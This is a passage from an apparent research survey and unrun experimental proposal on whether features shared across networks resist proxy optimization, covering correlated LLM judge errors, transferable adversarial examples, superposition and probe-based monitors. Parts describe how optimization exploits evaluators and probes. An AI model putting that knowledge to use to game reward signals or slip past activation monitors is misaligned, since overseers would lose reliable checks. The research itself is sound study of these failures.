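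A small amount of outside information worked better than the extra evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts used Qwen3 as the only evaluator and included the correct answer in its prompt for 1% of the training problems, accuracy declined only slightly. With correct answers for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

The collapse is less surprising given how often language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, the rate among 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

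Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so similar training need not explain all of this agreement. A search can exploit a shared mistake regardless of its cause.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same base architecture made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even after accounting for those factors. An ensemble of each company's best model may therefore be less varied than the number of companies suggests. Chen also found that choosing models from different families helps only a little. Among 15 recent models, errors on a mixed set of questions correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families. On a harder set, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38.

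With errors this similar, a panel may be no better than its best member. Kohli, whose nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones, compared the panel's majority vote with its most accurate judge on three sets of questions. The panel was right 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% of the time, and the best judge 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. Identifying the best judge requires knowing some of the correct answers. But even with access to the correct answers, more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

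Correlated mistakes also affect the measurement of the target. When Kim and colleagues used one language model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. A more accurate gold model would not necessarily avoid this, since the most accurate models made the most similar mistakes.

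## Flaws that models share

Even reward models with different pretraining overrated some of the same bad answers. Similarly, a small change designed to make one image classifier mislabel a photograph often makes others mislabel it too. The classifier result is the strongest evidence against the conjecture. Some of the shared mistakes seem to come from real regularities in the data, which suggests that a feature can be shared and track something real but still be easy to exploit.

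An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still get it right. It *transfers* if a model that wasn't used to make it also gets it wrong.

### How much two classifiers share

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted the separate ways to fool a network. They trained two networks of different depths on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each digit, they looked for changes at right angles to each other, so that no change was a mixture of the others. On average, about 44 changes fooled the first network, and about 25 of those also fooled the second. With two convolutional networks, about 15 changes fooled the first, and only two of those also fooled the second. A change counted if it caused any wrong label, so the two networks may not have made the same mistake.

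Some shared flaws come from the data. Tramèr and colleagues averaged all the 3s and all the 7s, then shifted each image in the direction from its own digit's average to the other's, without using any classifier to choose the change. Some of the shifted images had a faint trace of the other digit, but people could still read them easily. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. The average difference between 3s and 7s is a real property of the data, and all three classifiers were vulnerable because they relied on it.

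But two classifiers can do the same task accurately without sharing weaknesses. In another experiment, Tramèr and colleagues gave two pixels in the center of each image opposite signs if the digit was a 3 and the same sign if it was a 7. Neither pixel identifies the digit by itself, so a linear classifier can't use this clue, but a quadratic classifier can multiply the two pixels and get the right answer every time. Before this addition, over 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two classifiers. Afterward, changes that fooled one didn't fool the other, although both were still easy to fool.

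The example is artificial, but it suggests that classifiers share flaws when they rely on the same features. It also shows that a classifier can share no flaws with another and still be unsafe to optimize.

### Useful features that break easily

The best-known explanation for transfer comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Suppose there are two categories, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, and scale a feature f so that it averages zero and has a variance of 1. The feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label:

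E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is *robustly useful* if it still correlates with the label after an adversary makes the worst allowed change δ to each input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A *useful non-robust feature* meets the first condition but not the second.

For example, suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and each pixel's brightness averages 0.02 in one category and −0.02 in the other, varying independently with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel is a poor guide to the category. But the sum of all the pixels averages 200 in one category and −200 in the other, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right category about 98% of the time. If an adversary shifts every pixel by only 0.04 toward the other category, the sum moves by 400 and its sign is wrong about 98% of the time. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it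 from using such a feature.

To test whether real networks use features like this, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

1. Train a classifier on ordinary photographs.
2. Choose a new label for each photograph, then alter the pixels slightly until the classifier gives that label. A dog might still look like a dog to people, while the classifier labels it a cat.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered photographs with their new labels.
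4. Test the new classifier on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

If the alterations were only quirks of the first classifier, the second should learn nothing useful from them.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

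The fixed-rule result is the most surprising. If the rule labels every dog as a cat, a classifier that learns what the animals look like will call real dogs cats. Yet the new classifier was right on 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 10% for random guessing, so it must have learned a lot from alterations that people can barely see.

On this account, adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile patterns. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned the most from these images. The explanation predicts this result, though five architectures is a small sample.

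*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes that other models learn these features because they carry predictive information reliably present in real data. This complicates the conjecture that shared features are safer because they track something real.

Two responses narrowed the claim. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the altered images also contain faint traces of robust features, which could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-label version. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that reflect quirks of one classifier and no property of the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, but note that they don't transfer and that a new classifier can't learn from them. So networks have both kinds of flaw, and they are more likely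 to share the kind based on patterns in the data.

The main result also holds for medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five datasets. Networks trained only on non-robust features did better than chance on all five, with 59% accuracy on tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 82% on pneumonia X-rays (chance is 50%).

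Mouton and colleagues then damaged the test images with blur, noise and similar changes that didn't target any network. On the tissue slides, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 89% to 25%, while an adversarially trained network's fell from 76% to 46%. Networks that had only the non-robust features generally lost accuracy about as sharply as the ordinary ones. Non-robust features can therefore fail on unfamiliar images even without an attack, which suggests they may be unreliable in any search that goes beyond ordinary photographs.

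### Changing the training objective

The networks in the relabeling experiments all learned to predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything else. They compared four training objectives:

- *Supervised learning*: predict the label.
- *Contrastive learning*: give two altered copies of the same picture similar activations.
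- *Masked image modeling*: fill in hidden patches of a picture.
- *Diffusion*: remove random noise from a picture.

They first made two artificial versions of each dataset, one meant to contain only robust features and the other only non-robust ones. They altered images until a classifier's activations matched those for real photographs, using an adversarially trained classifier for the robust version and an ordinary one for the non-robust version. They then trained networks on both versions with each objective, added a linear classifier on top, and measured accuracy on ordinary photographs. *Relative usefulness* is that accuracy divided by the accuracy of a network trained with the same objective on ordinary photographs.

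On CIFAR-10, the robust features had a relative usefulness of at least 0.791 under every objective, while the non-robust features fell as low as 0.307. With supervised learning alone, Ilyas and colleagues' robust and non-robust features had scored almost the same, at 0.854 and 0.823. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories. Non-robust features scored 0.645 under supervised learning, 0.141 under diffusion and 0.074 under contrastive learning, while robust features scored 0.880, 0.861 and 0.775.

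The comparison favors supervised learning because the non-robust features came from a supervised classifier, so Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from networks trained with the other three objectives. The table shows the accuracy of new networks trained on these features.

| Source of the non-robust features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
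| Contrastive network | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image network | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion network | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each set was most useful under the objective that produced it, though only by a small margin for the masked-image network. Most other results were not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

Adversarial examples also transferred well between three supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between networks trained with different objectives. Some of that gap depended on how Li and colleagues designed the attack. Images altered to disrupt the contrastive objective lowered labeling accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simplified version of the attack lowered it to 33.2%, and images altered specifically to cause labeling errors lowered it to 0.8%. The masked-image and diffusion networks also had different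 architectures from the others, so the objective was not the only difference.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training rather than real features. That seems too strong, since a pattern that predicts the labels of unseen photographs is real in an important sense. But their results show that matching features across training objectives would exclude many fragile ones that matching across seeds would accept.

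Features that recur across training objectives don't guarantee robustness. The robust features were useful under all four objectives, yet ordinary networks trained on them were easy to fool. When each pixel could change by up to 4/255 of the brightness range, the supervised network's accuracy was 3.5% and the contrastive network's was 0.23%. Perhaps the networks learned new fragile patterns from the same images, or computed the robust features in a fragile way.

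### Crowded representations

Networks could also share flaws without relying on fragile patterns in the data. *Superposition* means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. If vⱼ is the direction for feature j and aᵢ is the strength of feature i, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all the other features

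Suppose the direction for peppers has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 100 unrelated features. An ordinary photograph contains only a few of those features, so they barely affect the pepper reading. But a search that raises all 100 by 0.2 adds 1 to the reading, as much as a real pepper with a strength of 1. The pepper feature does track real peppers, but the search raises its reading through the unrelated features that overlap with it.

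Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether such interference could explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. They trained small networks that had to represent more categories than they had dimensions, and varied which inputs tended to occur together. When the inputs were independent, networks with different seeds arranged the categories differently, and only 5% of adversarial examples transferred. Transfer rose to 33% when inputs occurred in pairs, and to 98% when the co-occurrences linked all the categories in a ring, which made every network arrange them in nearly the same way. When a network had enough dimensions to keep every category separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

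Larger image networks show some of the same structure. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on four sets of photographs and measured how much each pair of categories overlapped. The overlaps had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 across seeds, and similar categories, such as cats and dogs, were closer together. Retraining a network with a new seed would therefore reproduce much of the interference that a search can exploit.

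Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They suggest that it could also explain the relabeling experiment, because the alterations would contain mixtures of useful features. Their evidence from a full-sized network is indirect. In the last stage of a ResNet18, adversarial images activated 2.8 times as many SAE latents as ordinary photographs did. Nobody can yet control superposition directly in networks of that size, so how much it contributes is unknown. Gorton and Lewis say that researchers have not agreed on the cause.

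### Robust networks share more flaws

Adversarial training makes networks harder to fool but makes their remaining flaws more alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared the parts of images where small changes most easily mislead different classifiers. The similarity was consistently positive for pairs of robust classifiers, even when their architectures differed, and close to zero for pairs that included an ordinary classifier. Adversarial examples also transferred better between robust classifiers. Nanda and colleagues similarly found that adversarially trained networks with different architectures come to ignore many of the same changes.

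*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples made on robust networks fool a wide range of other models. It suggests this happens because robust networks respond to whole objects and other general visual concepts that many models also use, so disrupting those concepts affects those models too. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, found something similar without adversarial training. Removing batch normalization, a common step that rescales activations, made networks rely less on non-robust features, and adversarial examples made on those networks transferred better.

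These results complicate the explanation that transfer comes from non-robust features, since changes to robust features apparently transfer even better. They are also mixed evidence for the conjecture. Robust features seem to be both more widely shared and harder to exploit, as it predicts, but adversarial training may cause both properties without either causing the other. And when a search finds a flaw in a robust network, checking against another robust network is less likely to reveal it.

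### Small edits and SAE latents

SAE latents can be fragile too. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) searched for small edits to a text that would change its active latents in Gemma and Llama models. Replacing or adding a single token often switched a chosen latent on or off. A separate classifier could usually still detect the text's general subject from the model's activations, so the edits had usually preserved that information. But one word can change the meaning of a short text, so some of the changes in the latents may have been correct.

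It remains unknown whether a latent with close counterparts in other models is harder to manipulate, because the experiments did not compare shared latents with model-specific ones. They tested transfer between models only for whole sets of latents, and the edits still had an effect after transfer, though a weaker one.

### Which kinds of recurrence count

Agreement between networks that differ only in their seeds is weak evidence, and the Gaussian model from the theory section shows how much this can matter. Suppose features D and E both have a target variance of 1. D's errors have a variance of 0.1 from the seed, 0.1 from the architecture, 0.15 from the objective and 0.15 from the data. E has only a seed error, with a variance of 0.1. If all these errors are independent, and changing a factor makes the errors from it independent between the two networks, the correlations are:

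| What differs between the two networks | Feature D | Feature E |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Seed and architecture | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Seed, architecture and objective | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Seed, architecture, objective and data | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Matching across seeds ranks D slightly above E, but in a single network D converts only 67% of its proxy gain into target gain, while E converts 91%. The networks share fewer errors with each additional factor that differs between them, so the correlation comes closer to the true conversion rate.

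Experiments on transfer broadly support this reasoning, although none varied all four factors together. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compared 69 architectures and found that a new seed or new training settings changed a network's weaknesses less than a new architecture did. In the experiments with four objectives, the objective mattered more than the architecture. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) studied classifiers that try to spot fake media and found that which factor matters most also depends on the attack. A shared architecture mattered most for one type of attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered most for another.

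Recurrence across objectives and data is therefore stronger evidence than recurrence across seeds, but it can still mislead. A fragile pattern could recur across datasets because it appears in nearly all photographs, perhaps due to how cameras process images. A sound feature could also fail to recur. For example, a model trained only on images from near the equator might not learn the concept of snow.

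## A controlled design for the direct comparison

A literature search in December 2026 found no study that optimized shared and model-specific features of similar accuracy and then scored the results against an independent target. The protocol below is a proposal for such a study, built mostly from parts of the experiments already described. Nobody has run it, and its numbers are starting points.

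### The closest existing comparison

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared shared and model-specific features on outside targets, but without a search. They showed 162 image networks the same 22,248 photographs of objects and recorded how similar each network's late activations were for every pair of photographs. They summarized each network's similarities with 50 dimensions, each a list of how strongly every photograph expresses some property. A dimension's universality score is its average squared cosine with its one-to-one partners in the other 161 networks, corrected for the agreement that remains when the photographs are shuffled.

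Next, they split each network's dimensions into a more universal half and a more model-specific half, and used each half to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. The universal half was right 42% of the time and the model-specific half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The universal half also better predicted activity in macaque visual cortex.

This result mildly favors the conjecture, but the two halves differed in more than how widely they were shared. Human raters could find no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. A dimension without a theme is unlikely to predict anyone's choices, whether or not other networks have it. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports a similar imbalance. A linear classifier recovered more about ImageNet's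 categories from the shared part of the representations than from a private part of equal size.

Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between a dimension's universality and how much it contributed to the network's overall pattern of similarities. Model-specific dimensions that matter to their network are therefore not rare, which helps a matched experiment.

### The four arms

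The selection and aggregation claims need separate tests, so the experiment has four arms. Each arm maximizes a different proxy score for the same concept.

| Arm | Proxy score |
|---|---|
| Single shared | One shared feature in one network |
| Single specific | One model-specific feature in the same network |
| Averaged shared | The shared feature's versions in four networks, averaged |
| Averaged specific | Four model-specific features, one from each of the same four networks, averaged |

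Comparing the single shared arm with the single specific arm tests the selection claim. Comparing each averaged arm with its own single arm tests the aggregation claim, once for shared features and once for model-specific ones. Comparing the two averaged arms tests whether sharing still matters when both proxies use four networks.

The experiment should avoid comparing an averaged shared feature with a single model-specific one. That comparison would probably produce the biggest difference, but we could not separate the effect of choosing a shared feature from the effect of averaging.

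### Step 1: Collect and divide the models

The models should vary in seed, architecture, objective and training data, and each should have one of three roles. *Labeling models* determine which features count as shared. *Search models* contain the features that the experiment optimizes. *Held-out models* are not used for labeling or optimization.

About 30 labeling models may be enough if they are varied. When Mahner and colleagues repeated their analysis with 32 networks chosen at random, the new ranking of networks by universality had a correlation of 0.97 with the original. When they left out whole families of networks, the correlation was lower, at 0.83.

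The choice of labeling models also affects which features count as model-specific. Mahner and colleagues included 25 networks with the same architecture, each trained on one visual task such as removing noise or recognizing objects. Groups of these networks had average universality scores of 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full set. A feature from a noise-removal network might look model-specific only because few other networks in the comparison had learned that task. The labeling set should therefore include several models trained on each task.

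All models from the same family should have the same role. If ResNet-50s trained from different seeds were split among the labeling, search and held-out roles, the held-out models would provide little independent evidence. Afrin and Shihab took this precaution with reward models by keeping one from the Llama family out of every ensemble.

Adversarial training needs separate treatment because it makes networks ignore more of the same changes. Klabunde and colleagues compared only networks with the same strength of adversarial training. They found that it increased similarity for ordinary photographs on the full ImageNet, but there was no clear trend on a 100-category subset or on CIFAR-10. The simplest design uses only ordinary networks in the main experiment and repeats it with adversarially trained ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that robust classifiers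 have weaknesses in common, so the held-out models in that repeat should include some trained with other methods.

### Step 2: Choose concepts with an exact target score

A *renderer* is a program that draws a picture from a list of objects, positions, colors and lights. The list shows whether the scene contains a mug, and the program can compute how much of the picture the mug covers, so nobody has to judge whether the picture shows a mug, as they would with a photograph.

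Rendered scenes also separate features that go together in photographs, because the experimenter can place objects such as mugs and spoons independently.

Searching over known scene settings has a precedent. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) used a computer model of faces whose settings control each face's appearance. Six networks predicted people's judgments of face similarity about equally well on randomly generated faces, but faces synthesized to produce conflicting predictions revealed differences between the networks. Random scenes are therefore useful for measuring ordinary accuracy, but they may hide the failures this experiment is meant to find.

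Around 40 concepts would be a reasonable start, including objects, materials and simple arrangements such as a ball on a table. The experimenter should finalize the list before looking at any features.

### Step 3: Label the features

The labeling rule proposed earlier for sparse autoencoders applies here with two changes. The first is to add a test of the features' effect on the network's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass such a test alongside how many have similar decoder directions. In DINOv2, the share that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11, so the test should compare features within a layer.

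The other change concerns accuracy, which is a feature's correlation with the target score on random scenes. If two features each correlate with the target at r, their correlation with each other is r² when their errors are independent, and is never below 2r² − 1. With r = 0.9, these are 0.81 and 0.62. A highly accurate mug feature therefore can't be model-specific if other networks also have one.

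The experiment can avoid this by using moderately accurate features. If two features each correlate with the target score at r = 0.65 and their errors are independent, they correlate with each other at only 0.42. We could then call a feature shared if its counterparts correlate with it at 0.7 or more, and model-specific if nothing in the other networks correlates with it above 0.5. The original rule also requires that no linear map from another network can predict a model-specific feature. But such a map could predict the mug part of any mug feature, so the experimenter should first subtract the part that the target score explains and then test the remainder.

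With this restriction, results for moderately accurate features may not carry over to very accurate ones. A supplementary experiment could use accurate model-specific features for concepts that other networks lack, pairing each with a shared feature for a different concept of similar difficulty. Those pairs would test selection, but they couldn't supply features for the averaged-specific arm.

It is also worth labeling each feature twice, once by recurrence across seeds alone and once by recurrence across architectures, objectives and data. Comparing the results would show whether it matters how widely a feature recurs.

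### Step 4: Match the pairs

Each shared feature needs a model-specific partner in the same network that is similar in the following ways:

- Accuracy: the correlations with the target should differ by no more than 0.05.
- Selectivity: about as many other objects should raise the feature at least half as much as the concept does.
- Firing rate: the two features should be active in about the same share of scenes.
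- Layer: both should come from the same layer.
- Influence: removing either should change the network's output by a similar amount.

Such partners should exist, at least for SAE latents. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active latents tend to be shared, but that a significant number of unmatched latents are active more often than the latents found in every SAE.

Matching features on noisy measurements of accuracy can leave a hidden difference in their true accuracy. Suppose shared features have an average accuracy of 0.6, model-specific ones average 0.3, and a fifth of the variation in measured accuracy within each group is noise. If the experimenter pairs two features that both measure 0.65, the shared one's true accuracy is on average 0.64, but the model-specific one's is only 0.58. Noise is more likely to have raised the model-specific feature's score, because such a high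 score is unusual in its group. The shared feature would then do better under optimization for a reason unrelated to sharing. The experimenter can fix this by measuring accuracy on a very large number of scenes and confirming it on new ones, which takes little effort with a renderer.

Suppose that, after matching, both features have an accuracy of 0.65, and that the shared feature's versions correlate with each other at 0.75 and the model-specific feature's versions at 0.42. The Gaussian model from the theory section then predicts that both single arms will turn 42% of proxy gain into target gain, while the averaged-shared arm will reach 52% and the averaged-specific arm 75%. Averaging helps the model-specific feature more for the same reason that it helped feature B more than feature A. If the averaged-shared arm won instead, the Gaussian model would be wrong in the direction that favors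 the conjecture.

The experimenter should also test an unmatched sample of shared and model-specific features. People who choose features in practice won't match them, and shared features could still be the better choice if they are usually more accurate.

### Step 5: Optimize to the same proxy level

A feature that is hard to raise can appear to withstand optimization only because the search failed to raise it. Searches on shared and model-specific features should therefore stop at the same proxy scores, which are usually measured in standard deviations above the feature's average on random scenes. The stopping points could be 2, 4, 8 and 16 standard deviations.

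This scale only works for comparing features with similar firing rates. If a feature equals 1 when active and 0 otherwise, and is active in 20% of scenes, its value in those scenes is 2 standard deviations above its average. If it is active in 1% of scenes, its value in those scenes is about 10 standard deviations above average, even without any optimization.

Some searches will never reach the higher levels. The experimenter should report how often that happens in each arm and also compare the arms at equal search effort, because dropping the failed searches could favor one kind of feature.

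The experiment needs four searches:

| Search | What it can change | Image prior | Source of the target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | Which of K random scenes wins | Renderer | Scene list |
| Gradient on scene settings | Size, position, color and lighting of objects | Renderer | Scene list |
| Gradient on coarse and fine layers | Pixels, coarse patterns first | Mild | People |
| Gradient on free pixels | Every pixel | None | People |

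The gradient search on scene settings requires a renderer that can calculate how each setting affects each pixel. Objects should be able to shrink to nothing, so that the search can remove the mug if something else raises the score more.

The pixel searches have no exact target because their pictures don't come from a list of objects. Two separate groups of people should therefore name what each picture shows, without knowing which arm produced it. Best-of-K has no free-pixel version in the table because K random grids of pixels would all look like static.

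*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains why testing a single value of K would be a mistake. It covers tasks where each candidate is either correct or incorrect. Suppose the proxy scores of correct candidates follow a bell curve with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of incorrect candidates follow a bell curve with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. Choosing the higher-scoring of two candidates improves accuracy if μ_c is larger than μ_w. With a very large number of candidates, the highest-scoring one comes from the group with the larger standard deviation, even if that group's mean is lower.

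If correct candidates have the higher mean and incorrect ones the larger spread, accuracy first rises with K and then falls. The highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

K = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

With means one unit apart and standard deviations of 1 for correct and 1.3 for incorrect candidates, this happens at about 260 candidates. If the incorrect candidates' standard deviation were 1.1, it would happen at about 5 × 10²¹, more than any real search could sample. Two features could therefore look equally good at K = 16 and very different at K = 1,000. The other possible curves are a steady rise, a steady fall, and a fall followed by a rise.

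Best-of-K alone cannot cover the full range. For a feature whose activations follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 scenes averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100,000 about 4.4. The gradient searches are needed to reach higher levels, where heavy-tailed errors would do the most damage.

### Step 6: Compare the target scores

The main results are the average target score and the rate of spurious solutions at each proxy level. A spurious solution could be a rendered scene where the mug covers less than 1% of the picture, or a free-pixel image that fewer than half the raters call a mug. The experimenter should fix both definitions before running any search.

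Using the labeling models as judges too would bias the comparison toward shared features, which by definition have counterparts in those models. Suppose the matched features above, with an accuracy of 0.65, are both raised by 4 standard deviations. In the Gaussian model, the target rises by 2.6 standard deviations in both cases. The shared feature's counterpart in a labeling model rises by 3, but the model-specific feature's closest equivalent rises by only about 1.7. An experimenter who measured success by the rises in the labeling model would find a large advantage for the shared feature, although the two pictures are equally good.

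Held-out models reduce this problem but don't remove it, because a feature that recurs in 30 labeling models probably recurs in the held-out ones too. A fairer check is to train a mug detector on each held-out model's activations, using scenes with known contents, and apply the same detectors to every arm. The detectors can help distinguish shared errors from model-specific ones, but the target score still has to come from the scene list or the human raters.

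### How many concepts and models

A search can produce a thousand pictures from one mug neuron, but if that neuron also responds to doughnuts, many of the pictures may show doughnuts. We would then have a precise measurement of one neuron and little evidence about shared features in general. The sample size should therefore be counted in concepts and models, not pictures.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) shows that a single run can settle little. Wehner and Fritz trained a small language model to write less toxic replies, using either one *probe* (a simple classifier that reads a model's activations) or the average of ten. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% with one probe and 15% with ten. With 100 test prompts, the two versions differ by one reply. Wehner and Fritz ran each version with only one seed and warn that this limits their conclusions.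 The classifier that scored the replies had also labeled the probes' training data, so the target was not independent of the proxy.

To choose a sample size, let D be the difference between the two single arms in their rates of spurious solutions. With C concepts, M search models, P matched pairs and n pictures per feature, the uncertainty in D is roughly

Var(D) = V_c/C + V_m/M + V_p/P + V_i/(P·n)

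Here V_c is how much the true difference varies between concepts, V_m how much it varies between models, and V_p the remaining variation between pairs. V_i is the chance variation between pictures, which can't exceed 0.5 for the difference between two yes-or-no results. Suppose the standard deviations are 15 percentage points between concepts, 10 between models and 30 between pairs. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 standard errors at the usual 5% significance level, which gives:

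| Concepts | Search models | Matched pairs | Pictures per feature | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 240 | 20 | 13.9 points |
| 30 | 8 | 240 | 1,000 | 13.7 points |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 20 | 9.7 points |
| 40 | 20 | 267 | 20 | 10.8 points |
| 40 | 20 | 267 | 5 | 11.8 points |

Making 50 times as many pictures improves the result by only 0.2 points, while adding concepts and models improves it by about 4. Many networks won't have a suitable pair for every concept, but finding pairs for only a third of the combinations (267 out of 800) worsens the result by about one point. Five pictures per feature would probably be enough for the human ratings, which comes to about 2,700 pictures for the two single arms at each proxy level.

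The aggregation tests would be less precise because they would depend on about 40 groups. If a third of the combinations have pairs, each concept has six or seven usable networks, enough for one group of four.

The variances in this calculation are guesses. A pilot with about ten concepts and four models would give rough estimates for recalculating the sample size. A simple approach to the final analysis is to resample whole concepts and whole models many times and measure how much the difference varies.

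### What each result would mean

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Single shared beats single specific, and the gap grows faster than the proxy score | The selection claim is right, probably because shared features make fewer extreme errors |
| Single shared wins, but the gap grows only in proportion to the proxy score | The matching probably left a difference in accuracy, so it needs checking first |
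| Shared features win without matching but tie after matching | Sharing helps people find accurate or selective features but gives no further protection |
| The single arms tie, and both averaged arms beat them | The aggregation claim is right and the selection claim is not |
| Averaged specific beats averaged shared | Shared features contain more shared error, as the Gaussian model predicts |
| Averaged shared beats averaged specific | Errors that networks share are harder to exploit than model-specific ones, even after averaging |
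| Single specific beats single shared | Shared errors are easier to exploit, and the conjecture is wrong for these features |
| Shared features win only in the free-pixel search | Sharing protects against fine pixel patterns, which an image prior also suppresses |
| Shared features win only if they recur across objectives and data | Recurrence across seeds is too weak a standard |

The second row follows from the Gaussian formula, in which target gain is a fixed fraction of proxy gain. If a small difference in accuracy lowers the target score by 0.1 standard deviations at a proxy level of 2, it would lower it by 0.2 at 4 and 0.4 at 8. A gap that widens faster than this suggests that the two features' extreme errors differ. This comparison needs a target that can keep rising, so the mug's visible area is a better choice than a yes-or-no score.

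The last row would fit Kulveit's *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, because agreement that depends on a common training method could fail under a strong search.

A tie is informative only if the experiment is large enough. With 40 concepts, 20 models and 267 pairs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 7.6 points on either side of the estimate. An observed difference of 1 point would be evidence against a true benefit above 9 points, but it would still be consistent with a benefit of 5 points.

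### A version for language models

Math and programming problems also have exact targets, because a program can compare an answer with the correct one or run the code against tests. A *generator* model would write many solutions to each problem. Separate, frozen *reader* models would process each solution, and one feature's activation in a reader would be the proxy score. The four arms would stay the same, with readers in place of image networks.

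Suitable features probably exist. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) found that a linear function of a model's activations contains information about whether its reasoning is correct. *HSRM* (2026) applies a scorer with only 2 million parameters to a generator's activations to choose among its solutions. Both methods train a scorer on correct and incorrect solutions, whereas this experiment would look for individual neurons or SAE latents that already track correctness.

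Optimizing an internal feature of a language model is also practical. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to retract or correct its own false statements, using probes on the model's activations to provide the reward. With the best of 32 corrections inserted into the text, the full system was 58% less likely to make false claims than the original model. During training, the probes read an unchanged copy of the original model, so the model being trained couldn't raise its reward by altering the activations they read. The readers in the experiment proposed here should stay frozen for the same reason.

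Correctness may be a good source of model-specific features. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often a probe ranks a correct solution above an incorrect one, where guessing gives 50%. A probe trained on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored about 78%, but a probe translated from another model scored about 53%. GPT-OSS-20B therefore represents correctness in a form that a probe can read, but the translated probe did little better than guessing. The translation method may have caused the failure, so the result doesn't prove that the two models have no correctness feature in common.

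Even within one model, probes for "correctness" can pick up different things on different datasets. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, did worse than chance on another dataset, HaluEval. New probes trained on HaluEval scored 0.99 out of 1, and the probe directions for the two datasets were almost at right angles. Training on more than one dataset improved transfer considerably in the instruction-tuned models. An experimenter should therefore measure a feature's accuracy on several datasets before pairing it with another feature.

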